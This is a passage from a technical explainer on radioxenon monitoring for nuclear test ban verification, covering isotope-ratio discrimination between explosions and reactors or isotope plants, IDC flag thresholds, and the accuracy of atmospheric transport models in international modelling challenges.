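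With chimney data, analysts can subtract a known plant's contribution from a station's reading. *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities* (Kalinowski, 2025) describes how measured isotope ratios have already corrected some theoretical ones. But Bowyer warns that subtraction will never be sufficient, because it always leaves some uncertainty, which grows with the amount of xenon in the air. STAX also depends on plants agreeing to take part. In 2026, Broman's *Assessment of global radioxenon background*, a project at the Swedish defence agency FOI, was still modelling the northern hemisphere's background from "known or assumed sources".

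## Telling an explosion from a plant by isotope ratios

The concentration of xenon at a station depends on how much gas the source released and how far the wind has spread it. A small leak nearby can therefore give the same reading as a large one far away. Dilution does not change the isotope ratios, because the wind dilutes all four isotopes equally. The ratios depend on how the xenon formed, how long ago it formed, and whether it has mixed with other xenon on the way.

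### How the ratios change with time

In the ratios that analysts use, the isotope on top decays faster than the one below, so the ratio falls with time. Once the xenon has left its parent iodine behind, the ratio halves every

1 / (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)

where *T*₁ is the half-life of the faster isotope and *T*₂ that of the slower one. This gives 9.9 hours for Xe-135/Xe-133, 2.7 days for Xe-133m/Xe-131m, 3.8 days for Xe-133m/Xe-133 and 9.4 days for Xe-133/Xe-131m.

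While the iodine remains, it keeps producing xenon, at a different rate for each isotope. After one day, more than half of the iodine-133 has decayed, producing a lot of Xe-133 and some Xe-133m. Only 8 per cent of the iodine-131 has decayed, and very little of that has become Xe-131m, so fresh xenon from an explosion contains almost no Xe-131m.

Liu and colleagues at the CTBTO calculated the ratios for an explosion of uranium-235:

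| Days after explosion | Xe-135/Xe-133 | Xe-133m/Xe-133 | Xe-133m/Xe-131m | Xe-133/Xe-131m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.94 | 0.0645 | 155 | 2,410 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.0525 | 118 | 2,250 |
| 5 | 0.00937 | 0.0303 | 55.9 | 1,840 |
| 10 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0108 | 13.3 | 1,240 |
| 20 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00198 | 1.26 | 634 |

The low values for Xe-133m/Xe-133 follow from the decay of iodine-133. About 3 per cent of its decays produce Xe-133m, which decays 2.4 times as fast as Xe-133. Xenon produced only by iodine decay therefore has an activity ratio of at most 0.03 × 2.4, or about 0.07. A higher ratio requires xenon that came directly from fission and escaped before much of the iodine had decayed.

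The other ratios also depend on when the xenon separates from the iodine. Liu and colleagues' table seems to describe gas that separates from its iodine after about a day, because most of the ratios then fall at about the rate expected for xenon alone. Their name for the scenario, "full ingrowth", suggests instead that the iodine goes on producing xenon throughout.

If the gas stayed underground with its iodine, it would keep gaining Xe-131m for more than a week. A rough calculation from the half-lives and fission yields gives an Xe-133m/Xe-131m ratio of about 30 after five days and 5 after ten, compared with 55.9 and 13.3 in the table. The Xe-133/Xe-131m ratio would be about 800 and 300, compared with 1,840 and 1,240.

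Gas that escapes within minutes differs in the opposite direction, with a much higher Xe-133m/Xe-131m ratio. It contains even less Xe-131m, because no more than about one fission in 100 million produces it directly.

The ratio changes again during sampling because Xe-135 keeps decaying. If the concentration in the air is constant, the Xe-135/Xe-133 ratio in a 12-hour sample is about a third lower than in the air, and in a 24-hour sample it is about half the ratio in the air. Analysts correct for this, but the correction makes the ratio too high if the plume arrived only in the last hour of sampling.

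### The four-isotope plot

A single ratio seldom shows where xenon came from. An explosion's ratios start high and fall through all the lower values, so old xenon from an explosion can have the same ratio as fresh xenon from a reactor. Kalinowski, Axelsson and colleagues therefore compared pairs of ratios in *Discrimination of nuclear explosions against civilian sources based on atmospheric xenon isotopic activity ratios* (2010). Of the 15 possible pairs, the combination of Xe-135/Xe-133 and Xe-133m/Xe-131m separated explosions from reactors best.

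Most of the difference in isotope ratios between a reactor and an explosion comes from Xe-131m. Its parent, iodine-131, decays so slowly that a reactor has to run for weeks before Xe-131m builds up fully. By then, the ratio of Xe-133m to Xe-131m in the fuel has fallen to about 6. In an explosion, all the fission happens at once, and the ratio is still 155 a day later.

The four-isotope plot has Xe-133m/Xe-131m on the horizontal axis (*x*) and Xe-135/Xe-133 on the vertical axis (*y*), both on logarithmic scales. As xenon ages, its point moves down and to the left in a nearly straight line. The dividing line runs in roughly the same direction, so a point should stay on its own side however old the gas is. Analysts can therefore use the plot without knowing when the release happened. A sample lies on the reactor side, to the left of the line, if

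*y* > 10⁻⁶ × *x*^4.44

Analysts first subtract the uncertainty from *y* and add it to *x* so that they do not dismiss a sample close to the line.

Five days after the explosion in the table, *x* is 55.9. The line at that *x* is at *y* = 57, far above the explosion's *y* of 0.009. For a reactor with *x* = 6, the line is at *y* = 0.003, and fresh reactor xenon is well above it, typically with a *y* of a few tenths.

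The half-lives give the path of decay a slope of about 6.5, steeper than the line's published slope of 4.44, so ageing reactor xenon drifts slowly towards the explosion side. This hardly matters in practice, because the reactor xenon in the example would take about nine days to cross the line, and by then less than a millionth of its Xe-135 would be left.

### How well the line is tested

The team tested the method on more than 1,800 air samples from five sites in Europe and Canada. It worked very well for samples with all four isotopes, placing them on the reactor side. It could still dismiss about three-quarters of the samples that lacked Xe-135. Xenon from the Fukushima accident, which reached Takasaki in Japan with all four isotopes, also fell on the reactor side. These results show that the method produces few false positives, but they cannot show how often it would recognize a real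 explosion.

There is much less evidence from explosions. The 2010 paper includes 102 releases from American tests in Nevada, which began between 31.5 hours and 24.5 days after the explosion. Their ratios match those calculated for gas that stayed with its iodine until release. But nearly all the releases happened when workers drilled into the cavity or ventilated tunnels, so they provide little evidence about sudden leaks. The records also seldom include Xe-131m. The paper has only one late leak with a Xe-131m value, and that record lacks Xe-135.

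The four-isotope plot therefore includes no measured tests, and its explosion side is entirely calculated. Researchers in Vienna briefly irradiated a microgram of highly enriched uranium in a research reactor and found ratios close to the predicted ones, which supports the calculated decay. The experiment could not show how gas behaves in a cavity full of molten rock.

Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Approach to Screening Isotopic Signatures in Monitoring for Underground Nuclear Explosions*, studied this with 7,200 simulations. They varied 11 factors, including the yield (1 to 10 kilotons), the depth (50 to 200 metres) and how easily gas moves through the rock. Two processes had opposite effects:

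- If xenon's parent elements condense and fall into the molten rock, the remaining gas moves to the right on the plot, away from the line.
- If gas seeps out of the cavity, the gas left inside moves to the left, towards the line.

In the simulations, gas that reached the surface generally plotted further to the right than the simple calculation predicts. If the simulations are realistic, an explosion should be easier to distinguish from a plant than it appears on the original plot, at least before its gas mixes with other xenon. But Carrigan and colleagues call the line "an arbitrary boundary" and the plot "rarely useful", because Xe-135 becomes undetectable within hours or days.

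### Plumes too weak to plot

Suppose that 2 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 reaches a station five days after an explosion. This is ten times a typical detection limit of 0.2 mBq/m³. The table gives the other three isotopes:

- Xe-133m: 2 × 0.0303 = 0.06 mBq/m³
- Xe-135: 2 × 0.00937 = 0.02 mBq/m³
- Xe-131m: 2 / 1,840 = 0.001 mBq/m³

All three are below the limit. The station detects only Xe-133, and analysts cannot draw the plot.

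The plume would need about 370 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 on day 5 for all four isotopes to reach 0.2 mBq/m³. Before day 5, it would need even more because there is less Xe-131m. By day 10, the loss of Xe-135 would raise the requirement to more than 260,000 mBq/m³. The xenon detected at distant stations and linked to North Korean tests arrived at about 3 mBq/m³ or less.

In *Radioxenon Isotopes, Ratios, and Discrimination*, Ely, Eslinger and colleagues calculated how far from an explosion a station could still detect all four radioxenon isotopes. They assumed a one-kiloton plutonium explosion that leaked 0.1 per cent of its xenon, and a detection limit of 0.1 mBq/m³, which is lower than most current systems achieve.

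| Time of leak | All four isotopes detectable up to | Limiting isotope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 1,000 km | Xe-131m |
| 10 hours | about 2,500 km | Xe-135 |

If iodine escaped along with the xenon, it would produce more Xe-131m on the way, and stations could detect that isotope more than 3,000 km away. Xe-135 would then set the limit, at about 2,700 km.

These distances are short compared with the spacing of the network's stations. If the 40 planned xenon stations divided the Earth's surface equally, each would cover the area of a circle about 2,000 km in radius. The wind would also have to blow towards a station. A larger explosion or leak would extend the range, but a small, well-sealed test would probably never produce a sample with all four isotopes.

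### How mixing moves a sample

The plot assumes that all the xenon in a sample came from one source. If the plume in the example reaches a station where the air already contains 0.1 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m, Xe-133m/Xe-131m falls from 56 to

0.06 / (0.001 + 0.1) = 0.6

The explosion now plots deep in the reactor area, where an analyst with perfect instruments would dismiss it (a false negative). Only about 0.007 mBq/m³ of background Xe-131m, less than any station could measure, would be enough to move it across the line.

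Background xenon affects the ratio less when the plume is strong. With 400 mBq/m³ of Xe-133, the explosion itself would contribute about 0.22 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m. The same background would then reduce the ratio only to about 38, still on the explosion side. A plume strong enough for all four isotopes to be detected can therefore still be identified as an explosion's despite a small background, but perhaps not despite the xenon from a large isotope plant nearby.

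Mixing can also cause a false positive. Suppose a reactor release arrives with 40 mBq/m³ of Xe-133, 4 of Xe-135, 2 of Xe-133m and 0.2 of Xe-131m. Then *x* is 10 and *y* is 0.1, which is on the reactor side of the line, since the line is at a *y* of about 0.028 for that *x*. If another source adds 120 mBq/m³ of pure Xe-133, *y* falls to 4/160, or 0.025, and the sample crosses to the explosion side.

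Mixing is probably less likely to imitate an explosion than to hide one, because Xe-131m lasts longest and comes from many lawful sources. To imitate one, the added xenon must contain almost no Xe-131m, which may be true of Xe-133 from a hospital. If it brought just 0.01 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m, *x* would fall to 9.5 and the sample would stay on the reactor side.

### The flags in IDC reports

An early plan would have made isotope ratios part of the IDC's xenon levels. The plan, described in *Capability to detect and categorise real and hypothetical atmospheric concentrations of radioxenon* (Postelt, 2012), had five levels. A sample would reach Level 4 if either Xe-135/Xe-133 or Xe-133m/Xe-131m exceeded its limit, and Level 5 if both did. The working group of member states that handles verification considered five levels too complex. In 2011 it endorsed three levels based on concentration, with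 ratios reported separately as flags.

The IDC compares the lower limit of a ratio's uncertainty range with the threshold, so that an imprecise measurement does not raise a flag. In Postelt's version, the software divides a low estimate of the isotope in the numerator by a high estimate of the one in the denominator. If a sample contains 2.0 ± 0.3 mBq/m³ of Xe-135 and 0.35 ± 0.05 mBq/m³ of Xe-133, the simple ratio is 5.7. Using estimates 1.645 standard deviations from each value, the lower limit is 1.5/0.43, or about 3.5, so the sample would not raise a flag at a threshold of 5.

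In 2024 Liu and colleagues suggested changing all four thresholds. The durations below are interpolated from their table of ratios, so they apply to gas that separates from its iodine after about a day.

| Ratio | Current flag | An explosion exceeds it for | Suggested flag | An explosion exceeds it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xe-135/Xe-133 | above 5 | just over 1 day | above 1 | 2 days |
| Xe-133m/Xe-133 | above 0.3 | less than 1 day | above 0.01 | 10 days |
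| Xe-133m/Xe-131m | above 2 | 18 days | above 10 | 11 days |
| Xe-133/Xe-131m | above 1,000 | 13 days | above 500 | 23 days |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the current flags for Xe-135/Xe-133 and Xe-133m/Xe-133 "do not work", because a plume usually takes one to a few days to reach a station, and by then both ratios have often fallen below their thresholds. To see how often xenon from lawful sources would exceed these thresholds, the team compared them with ratios measured at Charlottesville, Virginia, from 2014 to 2023.

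**Xe-135/Xe-133.** More than 5 per cent of the Charlottesville ratios exceeded 5. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 1 can only increase false alarms, and an explosion's ratio would stay above the threshold for less than one extra day. Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues (2025) found no ratio above 5 in chimney data from isotope plants and power reactors. Few reactors have chimney detectors, so the high readings at Charlottesville may still come from nearby reactors that were starting up.

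**Xe-133m/Xe-133.** French, Swedish and Canadian analysts proposed a threshold of 0.1 in 2017, having found no lawful source that clearly exceeded it in ten years of data. But the table gives the explosion a ratio of only 0.0645 after one day, so this threshold would miss it too, though it would catch a prompt leak of xenon that fission produced directly. The suggested threshold of 0.01 would flag xenon from a reactor in steady operation for about six days, because that xenon starts at a ratio of about 0.03. It would also flag any sample with 0.2 mBq/m³ of Xe-133m unless the sample contained at least 20 mBq/m³ of Xe-133.

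Raising the Xe-133m/Xe-131m threshold from 2 to 10 seems the most useful change. At Charlottesville, more than 5 per cent of the ratios exceeded 2, but less than 5 per cent exceeded 10. The ratio from an explosion would still stay above 10 for about 11 days, or closer to a week if the xenon stayed with its parent iodine.

**Xe-133/Xe-131m.** About 95 per cent of the Charlottesville ratios were below 30, so a threshold of 500 would cause few false alarms there, but it would also detect few explosions. If a station can detect Xe-131m only at 0.2 mBq/m³ or more, a ratio of 500 requires at least 100 mBq/m³ of Xe-133. The ratio in gas that stayed underground with its iodine would fall below 500 after about a week.

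Liu and colleagues also propose setting limits from each station's background, as the IDC already does for concentrations. At Charlottesville the limit for Xe-133/Xe-131m would be about 30. This could reveal explosions that the fixed limits miss. It would not reveal the plume in the earlier example, because the plume's ratio falls to about 20 when it mixes with 0.1 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m. The Charlottesville data cover the years before and after Chalk River stopped making isotopes in 2016, so they may not represent today's background well.

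### Where isotope plants fall on the plot

Medical isotope plants are harder to distinguish from explosions than power reactors are, because they irradiate their uranium for only a few days. By a rough calculation, xenon from a target irradiated on the Belgian producer IRE's schedule has an Xe-133m/Xe-131m ratio of about 45. Xenon from an explosion reaches the same ratio after about six days. On the four-isotope plot, fresh xenon from such a target lies among the explosions.

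Simulations from 2009 onwards gave this result in more detail. In *Isotopic noble gas signatures released from medical isotope production facilities* (2010), Saey, Bowyer and Ringbom calculated the isotope mixtures for six large plants and compared them with those from explosions. Many specialists concluded that ratios could not reliably distinguish plants from explosions. In *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020), Kirchner, Gerfen and colleagues wrote that plants may produce ratios "indistinguishable from those of nuclear explosions".

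Air measurements had already given reason to doubt this. Samples from Ottawa, near the Chalk River plant, did not fall on the explosion side, although Kalinowski, Axelsson and colleagues had expected them to. The team suspected that the fresh gas had mixed with Xe-131m from stored waste and from the site's iodine-131 production.

Chimney data from the STAX project have since confirmed the discrepancy at the source. In September 2025 Kalinowski presented measurements from two isotope plants, all of which fell on the reactor side of the line. His team simulated five possible explanations:

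| Explanation | Result |
|---|---|
| Xenon from a store of old iodine | Reactor side, but too close to the line |
| Xenon and iodine building up over several batches | Slightly further, but still not far enough |
| Iodine alone building up over several batches | Slightly further, but still not far enough |
| Old xenon mixing with fresh xenon | Covers the whole range of the data |
| Xenon from old iodine mixing with fresh xenon | Covers the whole range and more |

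Only mixing could account for the full spread. The equipment that traps the gas may be one reason it happens. Suppose 1 per cent of each batch leaks out at once and the trap holds the rest for 21 days. By then only about 0.1 per cent of the Xe-133m is left, but 29 per cent of the Xe-131m. If a batch starts with 45 units of Xe-133m for every unit of Xe-131m, the chimney releases

- 0.45 units of fresh Xe-133m and about 0.05 of old, or 0.50 in total
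- 0.01 units of fresh Xe-131m and about 0.29 of old, or 0.30 in total

The ratio is about 1.7 instead of 45. The fresh leak still supplies some Xe-135, which keeps the sample well above the line.

Data from a pause in production support the explanation, because the plant's ratios moved along the path expected from decay when no fresh gas was coming in. However, mixing does not account for the full spread in a plot of the three isotopes other than Xe-135.

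The finding weakens the older view that isotope plants generally look like explosions, but it comes from only two plants. A plant that stores little old gas or has a sudden large leak could behave differently. Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues also found outliers with Xe-133m/Xe-131m above 2, the IDC's current threshold, so plant releases can still be flagged. This is consistent with the plot, because a ratio above 2 can still be below the dividing line, which is at about 19 when Xe-135/Xe-133 is 0.5.

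### When Xe-131m is missing

According to Kalinowski, plant releases differ from explosions "whenever 131mXe is present". The freshest gas contains the least Xe-131m, so the chimney detector is probably least likely to find it in the releases that most resemble an explosion. The problem is worse at a distant station, where Xe-131m from a plant may be too dilute to detect even if the chimney detector measured it easily.

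When a station detects only one of two isotopes, analysts can replace the missing value with the highest concentration the station might have missed. If a sample contains 1 mBq/m³ of Xe-133m and less than 0.2 mBq/m³ of Xe-131m, the true ratio is above 5. Both a steady reactor and a recent explosion produce ratios higher than that, so the origin remains uncertain. With 10 mBq/m³ of Xe-133m and the same limit for Xe-131m, the ratio would be above 50, which would rule out most reactor xenon but not a fresh release from an isotope plant.

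The same substitution can distort emission data. Kalinowski's team calculated a hypothetical plant's annual ratios twice, counting undetected isotopes first as zero and then at the detection limit, and the results differed by several orders of magnitude. Some of the reactor data behind the original plot are annual totals, and 140 of the 340 data sets report neither Xe-131m nor Xe-133m.

The other three isotopes are often easier to detect than Xe-131m. Ely and colleagues calculated that if xenon from their one-kiloton explosion leaked promptly, all three would be detectable up to about 2,300 km away, more than twice the distance for all four. But Kalinowski, Axelsson and colleagues found that their method could not separate explosions from reactors without Xe-131m.

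To get more information from these three isotopes, Kalinowski, Yamba and Steinhauser (2025), in *Nuclear event source type characterization with three-dimensional spatial analysis*, plot three ratios in three dimensions and view the plot along the direction of decay. A sample then stays in the same place as it ages. Each type of source forms a narrow line, and the types are hard to tell apart only where two lines cross.

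The method draws on about 100 measured releases from Nevada, data that the four-isotope plot lacks. But three isotopes give only two independent ratios, since the third follows from the other two, so some of the narrowness may come from the geometry. Kalinowski and colleagues consider this combination usable for dating an explosion from 1 to 11 days afterwards, but Xe-135 would usually become undetectable at a distant station long before day 11. Mixing with xenon from other sources would also move the points.

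Chimney data can help somewhat even when a station detects only one isotope. Kalinowski's team found that the amounts of certain isotopes in a release rise and fall together, in proportions that depend on the type of source. Analysts can use these proportions to estimate how much of a second isotope a suspected plant should have released, and then check whether the station should have detected it.

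Another option is to measure argon-37, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 35 days that forms when neutrons from an underground explosion hit calcium in the rock. Kirchner and colleagues calculated that routine emissions from the most common type of power reactor would be far below the natural background even at moderate distances.

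## Tracing a detection to known sources

When isotope ratios don't identify the source of a sample, analysts look at where the air came from. They use an atmospheric transport model, which calculates from weather data how a gas spreads, to check whether xenon from a known plant could have reached the station at the time of the detection and in the amount measured. If the plant appears to account for only part of the xenon, the rest may have come from another source, or the model may have underestimated the plant's contribution.

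### Forward from a plant, backward from a station

Most of these models follow virtual particles through the air. In a forward run, the program

1. releases a large number of particles at the plant's chimney, each representing a small share of the gas
2. moves them with the winds in the weather data, adding random steps for turbulence
3. counts how many are in the air around the station while it is collecting a sample

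In a backward run, the program releases particles at the station during the collection period, traces them back in time along the winds, and records where and when they were near the ground. A release at one of those places and times could have contributed to the sample.

Forward runs are efficient for modelling how one plant affects many stations, and backward runs for checking one sample against many possible sources. The IDC routinely calculates backward runs with FLEXPART, according to *International challenge to model the long-range transport of radioxenon* (Maurer, Baré and colleagues, 2018).

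In principle, forward and backward simulations give the same answer, but *International Challenge to Predict the Impact of Radioxenon Releases* (Eslinger, Bowyer and colleagues, 2016) points out that they differ slightly in practice. When one group in the study raised the number of simulated particles from 3 million to 40 million and changed nothing else, the correlation between predicted and measured concentrations rose from 0.79 to 0.93.

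Either kind of run gives the source-receptor sensitivity, *M*, which covers dilution and radioactive decay on the way. The concentration at the station is

*C* = *S* × *M*

where *S* is the amount released in becquerels and *M* has the unit "per cubic metre". If a plant releases 10¹² Bq and *M* is 10⁻¹⁵ per m³, the station should measure

10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻³ Bq/m³ = 1 mBq/m³

This is the concentration the gas would have, ignoring decay, if it had spread evenly through a layer of air 1,000 km long, 1,000 km wide and 1 km deep.

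The wind changes from day to day, so each release period has its own sensitivity, and analysts add up the contributions from all the periods. Suppose the plant releases 10¹² Bq on Monday, when *M* is 10⁻¹⁵, and 5 × 10¹² Bq on Tuesday, when *M* is 10⁻¹⁶. The sample should contain 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 mBq/m³. An analyst who knew only the average release, 3 × 10¹² Bq a day, would predict 3.0 + 0.3 = 3.3 mBq/m³, more than twice as much.

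### Subtracting a plant's share

Suppose a station measures 1.5 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 and the model predicts 1.0 from a known plant, with an error of 15 per cent. Subtraction leaves 0.5 ± 0.15 mBq/m³. The excess is more than three times its uncertainty, so there is probably another source.

If the model predicts 10 mBq/m³ and the station measures 10.5, the excess is still 0.5 mBq/m³, but a 15 per cent error is now 1.5 mBq/m³, so the excess is indistinguishable from zero. Random counting error adds further uncertainty to both results.

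At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate that the IDC uses for its decision thresholds, and ignoring counting error, analysts could recognize an excess only above about 0.25 mBq/m³ in the first case and 2.5 mBq/m³ in the second. The smallest leak they can recognize therefore grows in proportion to the plant's contribution. If the model error were 40 per cent, the two thresholds would be about 0.7 and 6.6 mBq/m³.

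A percentage error also assumes that the model has put the plume in roughly the right place. Plumes have sharp edges, so a small error in wind direction can make the model predict almost no xenon where the station measures a lot, and the whole plume then looks unexplained. If the model instead predicts a large plume at a station that the plume missed, an analyst may attribute xenon from a test to the plant.

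For this reason, Eslinger and colleagues suggest a more cautious check. Analysts can see whether the predicted background rises at the same time as the measured concentration, instead of subtracting one from the other. If the two rise together, the plant is a plausible source even if the amounts differ. But such a match cannot rule out a smaller contribution from a test.

### Three international challenges

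Modelling groups have predicted xenon concentrations from real chimney data in three joint exercises to find out how large the errors are. The groups included weather services, national data centres and nuclear research institutes.

| | First (2015) | Second (2016) | Third (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking part | 13 participants from 7 countries | 17 organizations from 10 countries | 14 organizations from 10 countries |
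| Plants | IRE, Belgium | ANSTO, Australia | IRE and Chalk River, Canada |
| Stations | Schauinsland | Six in the Southern Hemisphere | Schauinsland, Stockholm, St. John's, Charlottesville |
| Period modelled | November–December 2013 | May–June 2013 | June–November 2014 |
| Chimney data | Every 15 minutes | Hourly | Daily |

In the first challenge, participants used IRE's release data to predict the Xe-133 in 24-hour samples at Schauinsland, 376 km away. They submitted 26 sets of predictions. The table compares three of the better sets with the five highest measurements, in mBq/m³. The last column gives the average of four submissions that Eslinger and colleagues selected afterwards.

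| Measured | Canadian model | Austrian model | British model | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.8 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 4.2 | 18.6 |
| 6.2 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| 4.2 | 2.2 | 12.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 3.2 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

In the paper's results, only some models reached the 10 to 15 per cent accuracy that some accounts give for this challenge, and only for some samples. The Canadian and Austrian models came within 15 per cent of the highest peak, but the Austrian model predicted three times the measured value for another sample. Eslinger and colleagues list 25 predictions from five individual submissions, all among the better ones by some measure, and only 7 were within about 15 per cent of the measured value.

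The paper concludes that, in general, a combination of models can predict large concentrations to within 40 per cent. Even this is optimistic for a new detection, because the team chose the four models by testing combinations of submissions against the measurements. An analyst with a suspicious sample cannot know in advance which models will do best. The average of all 26 submissions, which required no such choice, was within a factor of five of the measurement in 61 per cent of samples.

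No submission that used only IRE's releases predicted the low concentrations well, because Xe-133 also reached Schauinsland from other sources. Earlier measurements had found more than 0.1 mBq/m³ of Xe-133 in about 90 per cent of samples there even when IRE was shut down.

Schoeppner and colleagues repeated the exercise, adding estimated releases from European power reactors and other weak sources to IRE's. They had to assume that each weak source released the same amount every day. The share of predictions within a factor of five rose from 23 to 69 per cent, but the high peaks hardly changed.

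### Across the Southern Hemisphere

The second challenge covered much longer distances and was a blind test. Many participants work for national data centres and could look up the station measurements, so the organizers kept the plant's releases from them. Participants calculated the sensitivity for each release period. The organizers then multiplied it by the actual release and added up the products. Maurer, Baré and colleagues describe how 30 simulations with daily release periods performed at each station:

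| Station | Distance from plant | Typical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 680 km | Twice the measured peak, and mostly too early |
| Chatham Island | 3,000 km | Missed the main peak |
| Darwin | 3,150 km | About half the measured peaks |
| Tahiti | 6,140 km | Right time, amount within about 50% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 15,500 km | Nothing detectable, as expected |
| Tristan da Cunha | 17,000 km | Right time, about a quarter of the measured peak |

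(The last two distances follow the path of the plume, and some stations had slightly fewer than 30 simulations.)

Accuracy did not depend on distance. At Melbourne, the nearest station, an Austrian simulation predicted almost 6 mBq/m³ for a sample in which the station detected no xenon. The simulation placed more than 20 mBq/m³ in the air 1 km above the city and mixed too much of it down to the ground. A weather balloon had recorded layers of warmer air over cooler air, which hinder such mixing, but the simulation's weather data did not include them.

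On average, only 32 per cent of predictions were within a factor of five of the measurement. The models correctly predicted whether xenon would be above or below the detection limit in about 80 per cent of samples, but a high score was easier to achieve because most samples contained no detectable xenon. At Melbourne, where only one sample exceeded the limit, a model that always predicted a level below it would have scored almost perfectly.

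Hourly release data gave no better results than daily data. The release measurements were uncertain by at least 20 per cent, but this mattered little because errors in the weather data and models were usually larger.

But the challenge also showed that an annual average can miss an important event. On 29 May 2013, ANSTO released 3.7 × 10¹³ Bq in a single hour, about 670 times its median hourly release. That release caused the main peaks at Tahiti, Chatham Island and Tristan da Cunha.

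### How much daily data help

The third challenge directly tested the value of chimney data. Participants modelled the same period using the plants' daily releases and, separately, annual totals spread evenly over the year. Most also included other sources from a list of 168 nuclear power plants, 24 research reactors, and seven other isotope and research facilities.

*Third international challenge to model the medium- to long-range transport of radioxenon* (Maurer, Galmarini and colleagues, 2022) rated the predictions with scores that combine several measures, such as correlation and average bias. Across all samples, daily release data gave no better scores than annual averages. For samples in which at least half of the xenon came from IRE or Chalk River, daily data improved the scores by about 10 per cent. Adding the other sources improved the overall scores by about 18 per cent, even though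 their releases were only estimates.

The result makes sense for the European stations because precise data for IRE left most of the background uncertain. On average, that plant supplied less than 40 per cent of the modelled xenon at Schauinsland and Stockholm. At the two North American stations, nearly all of the modelled xenon came from Chalk River, so the transport model probably limited the benefit of precise data more there. A sample also combines releases from two to eight days, so high and low days partly cancel out.

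Daily data can matter a great deal for a single sample. Maurer and colleagues selected samples linked to unusually large or small releases and compared one model's predictions for them. All concentrations are in mBq/m³ and include contributions from the other known sources.

| Station and date (2014) | Measured | Predicted with daily data | Predicted with annual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlottesville, 2 August | 18.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
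| Charlottesville, 1 October | 4.8 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Charlottesville, 2 November | 0.5 | 1.2 | 21.1 |
| Stockholm, 7 July | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Stockholm, 3 September | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Stockholm, 13 October | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For 2 November, the prediction based on the annual average was 40 times the measured value, and using daily data removed most of the error. For 2 August, even daily data left 14.5 mBq/m³ unexplained, several times the highest readings that analysts have linked to North Korean tests. No state declared a nuclear test in 2014, so the excess probably came from a model error or an unlisted source. For 1 October, the prediction for Chalk River alone was 6.9 mBq/m³, more than the station measured, so the model must have carried too much of the plant's xenon to the station.

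The benefit of chimney data also depends on distance. In a study of a full year of IRE's releases, cited by Maurer and colleagues, the data clearly improved predictions for Paris, 250 km away, but made no difference at Spitsbergen and other places more than 1,000 km away. ANSTO's release in May 2013 was visible much further away, but it was exceptionally large.

Running many models is a common way to reduce errors, but it helps only if the models make different mistakes. The third challenge produced 26 to 28 simulations for each station, but their errors were so similar that, by one statistical measure, they were equivalent to only three or four independent models. Many groups use the same programs and weather data, so their simulations can all put a plume in the same wrong place. Agreement among 20 such simulations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent ones.

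### Britain's live feed from Belgium

The UK National Data Centre at Aldermaston in southern England uses these methods daily. Its xenon system is similar to those at IMS stations and sits about 400 km from the IRE plant in Belgium. *Analysis of environmental radioxenon detections in the UK* (Goodwin, Davies and Britton, 2021) describes how the centre flags significant detections and investigates them with transport simulations and a real-time feed from the plant's chimney monitor. The analysts compare the xenon they expect from IRE with what they measured, including the ratios of the four isotopes.

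With live data, analysts can check a detection as soon as they measure it, without asking the plant for its records. They can also see when the plant released little or nothing, which makes it easier to rule out IRE as the source.

However, simulations that use only IRE's releases generally predict less xenon than the station measures, according to Maurer and colleagues' summary of the British work. Errors in the weather data may be part of the reason, but fresh plumes also mix with older xenon, possibly from other places. Goodwin's team considers it very unlikely that a European station will detect a release from one plant without also detecting xenon from others.

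### Working back to an unknown source

If no known source explains a detection, analysts can work backwards to find which location and release would explain it. This inverse problem usually has many possible solutions when there are only a few measurements.

Yee, Hoffman and Ungar (2014), in *Bayesian Inference for Source Reconstruction*, tested such a method on Chalk River, whose position and typical emissions they knew. They averaged 36 Xe-133 samples, taken in December 2011 at St. John's, Charlottesville, and Ashland, Kansas, over three-day periods to get eight measurements.

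The method works as follows:

1. A backward run for each measurement follows the air back for 14 days and gives the sensitivity to a release at every place and time.
2. The program starts by treating every location in a region covering most of North America as equally likely, along with a very wide range of release rates.
3. It tries one location and rate after another. The backward runs already contain the sensitivities, so it can predict the eight concentrations for each trial by simple multiplication.
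4. It gives more weight to trials whose predictions fit the measurements, and so builds up a map of where the source probably is.

The estimated location depended heavily on how the team described errors in the transport model. When they first assumed an error of 50 per cent in each prediction, the best estimate was 572 km from Chalk River, and the true location lay outside the method's 95 per cent probability range.

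The team then gave each of the eight predictions its own unknown correction factor between 0.1 and 10. This reduced the distance to 44 km, and the true location and release rate were within the 95 per cent ranges. The estimated rate was within 20 per cent of the true rate.

This success may not be repeated in a real investigation, because the team knew the right answer when it changed the method. The new version also had to estimate 11 unknowns (latitude, longitude, release rate and eight correction factors) from eight measurements. Doubling the release rate and halving all the correction factors gives the same predictions, so the measurements alone cannot determine the rate. The limits the team set for the factors must have helped produce the good estimate.

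Chalk River was easy to trace for other reasons too. It was by far the strongest source in the region, and the method assumed a single source with a constant release. A leak from a nuclear test, however, could be short and weak, and its xenon would arrive mixed with xenon from other sources.

### Simulated tests in real data

Researchers have few confirmed xenon leaks from nuclear tests on which to practise separating a test from the background. *Final results of the 1st Nuclear Explosion Signal Screening Open Inter-Comparison Exercise* (Maurer, 2023) describes an exercise that ran from late 2021 to late 2022. To create more cases, the organizers added simulated explosion signals to real IMS measurements from 2014, and participants had to find the samples that civilian sources could not explain.

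The data covered 23 stations and 424 explosions of one kiloton each, at 53 locations and eight different times. The slides by Maurer, Liu and colleagues (2023), *1st Nuclear Explosion Signal Screening Open Inter-Comparison Exercise 2021*, give the assumed releases:

| | Underground | Underwater |
|---|---|---|
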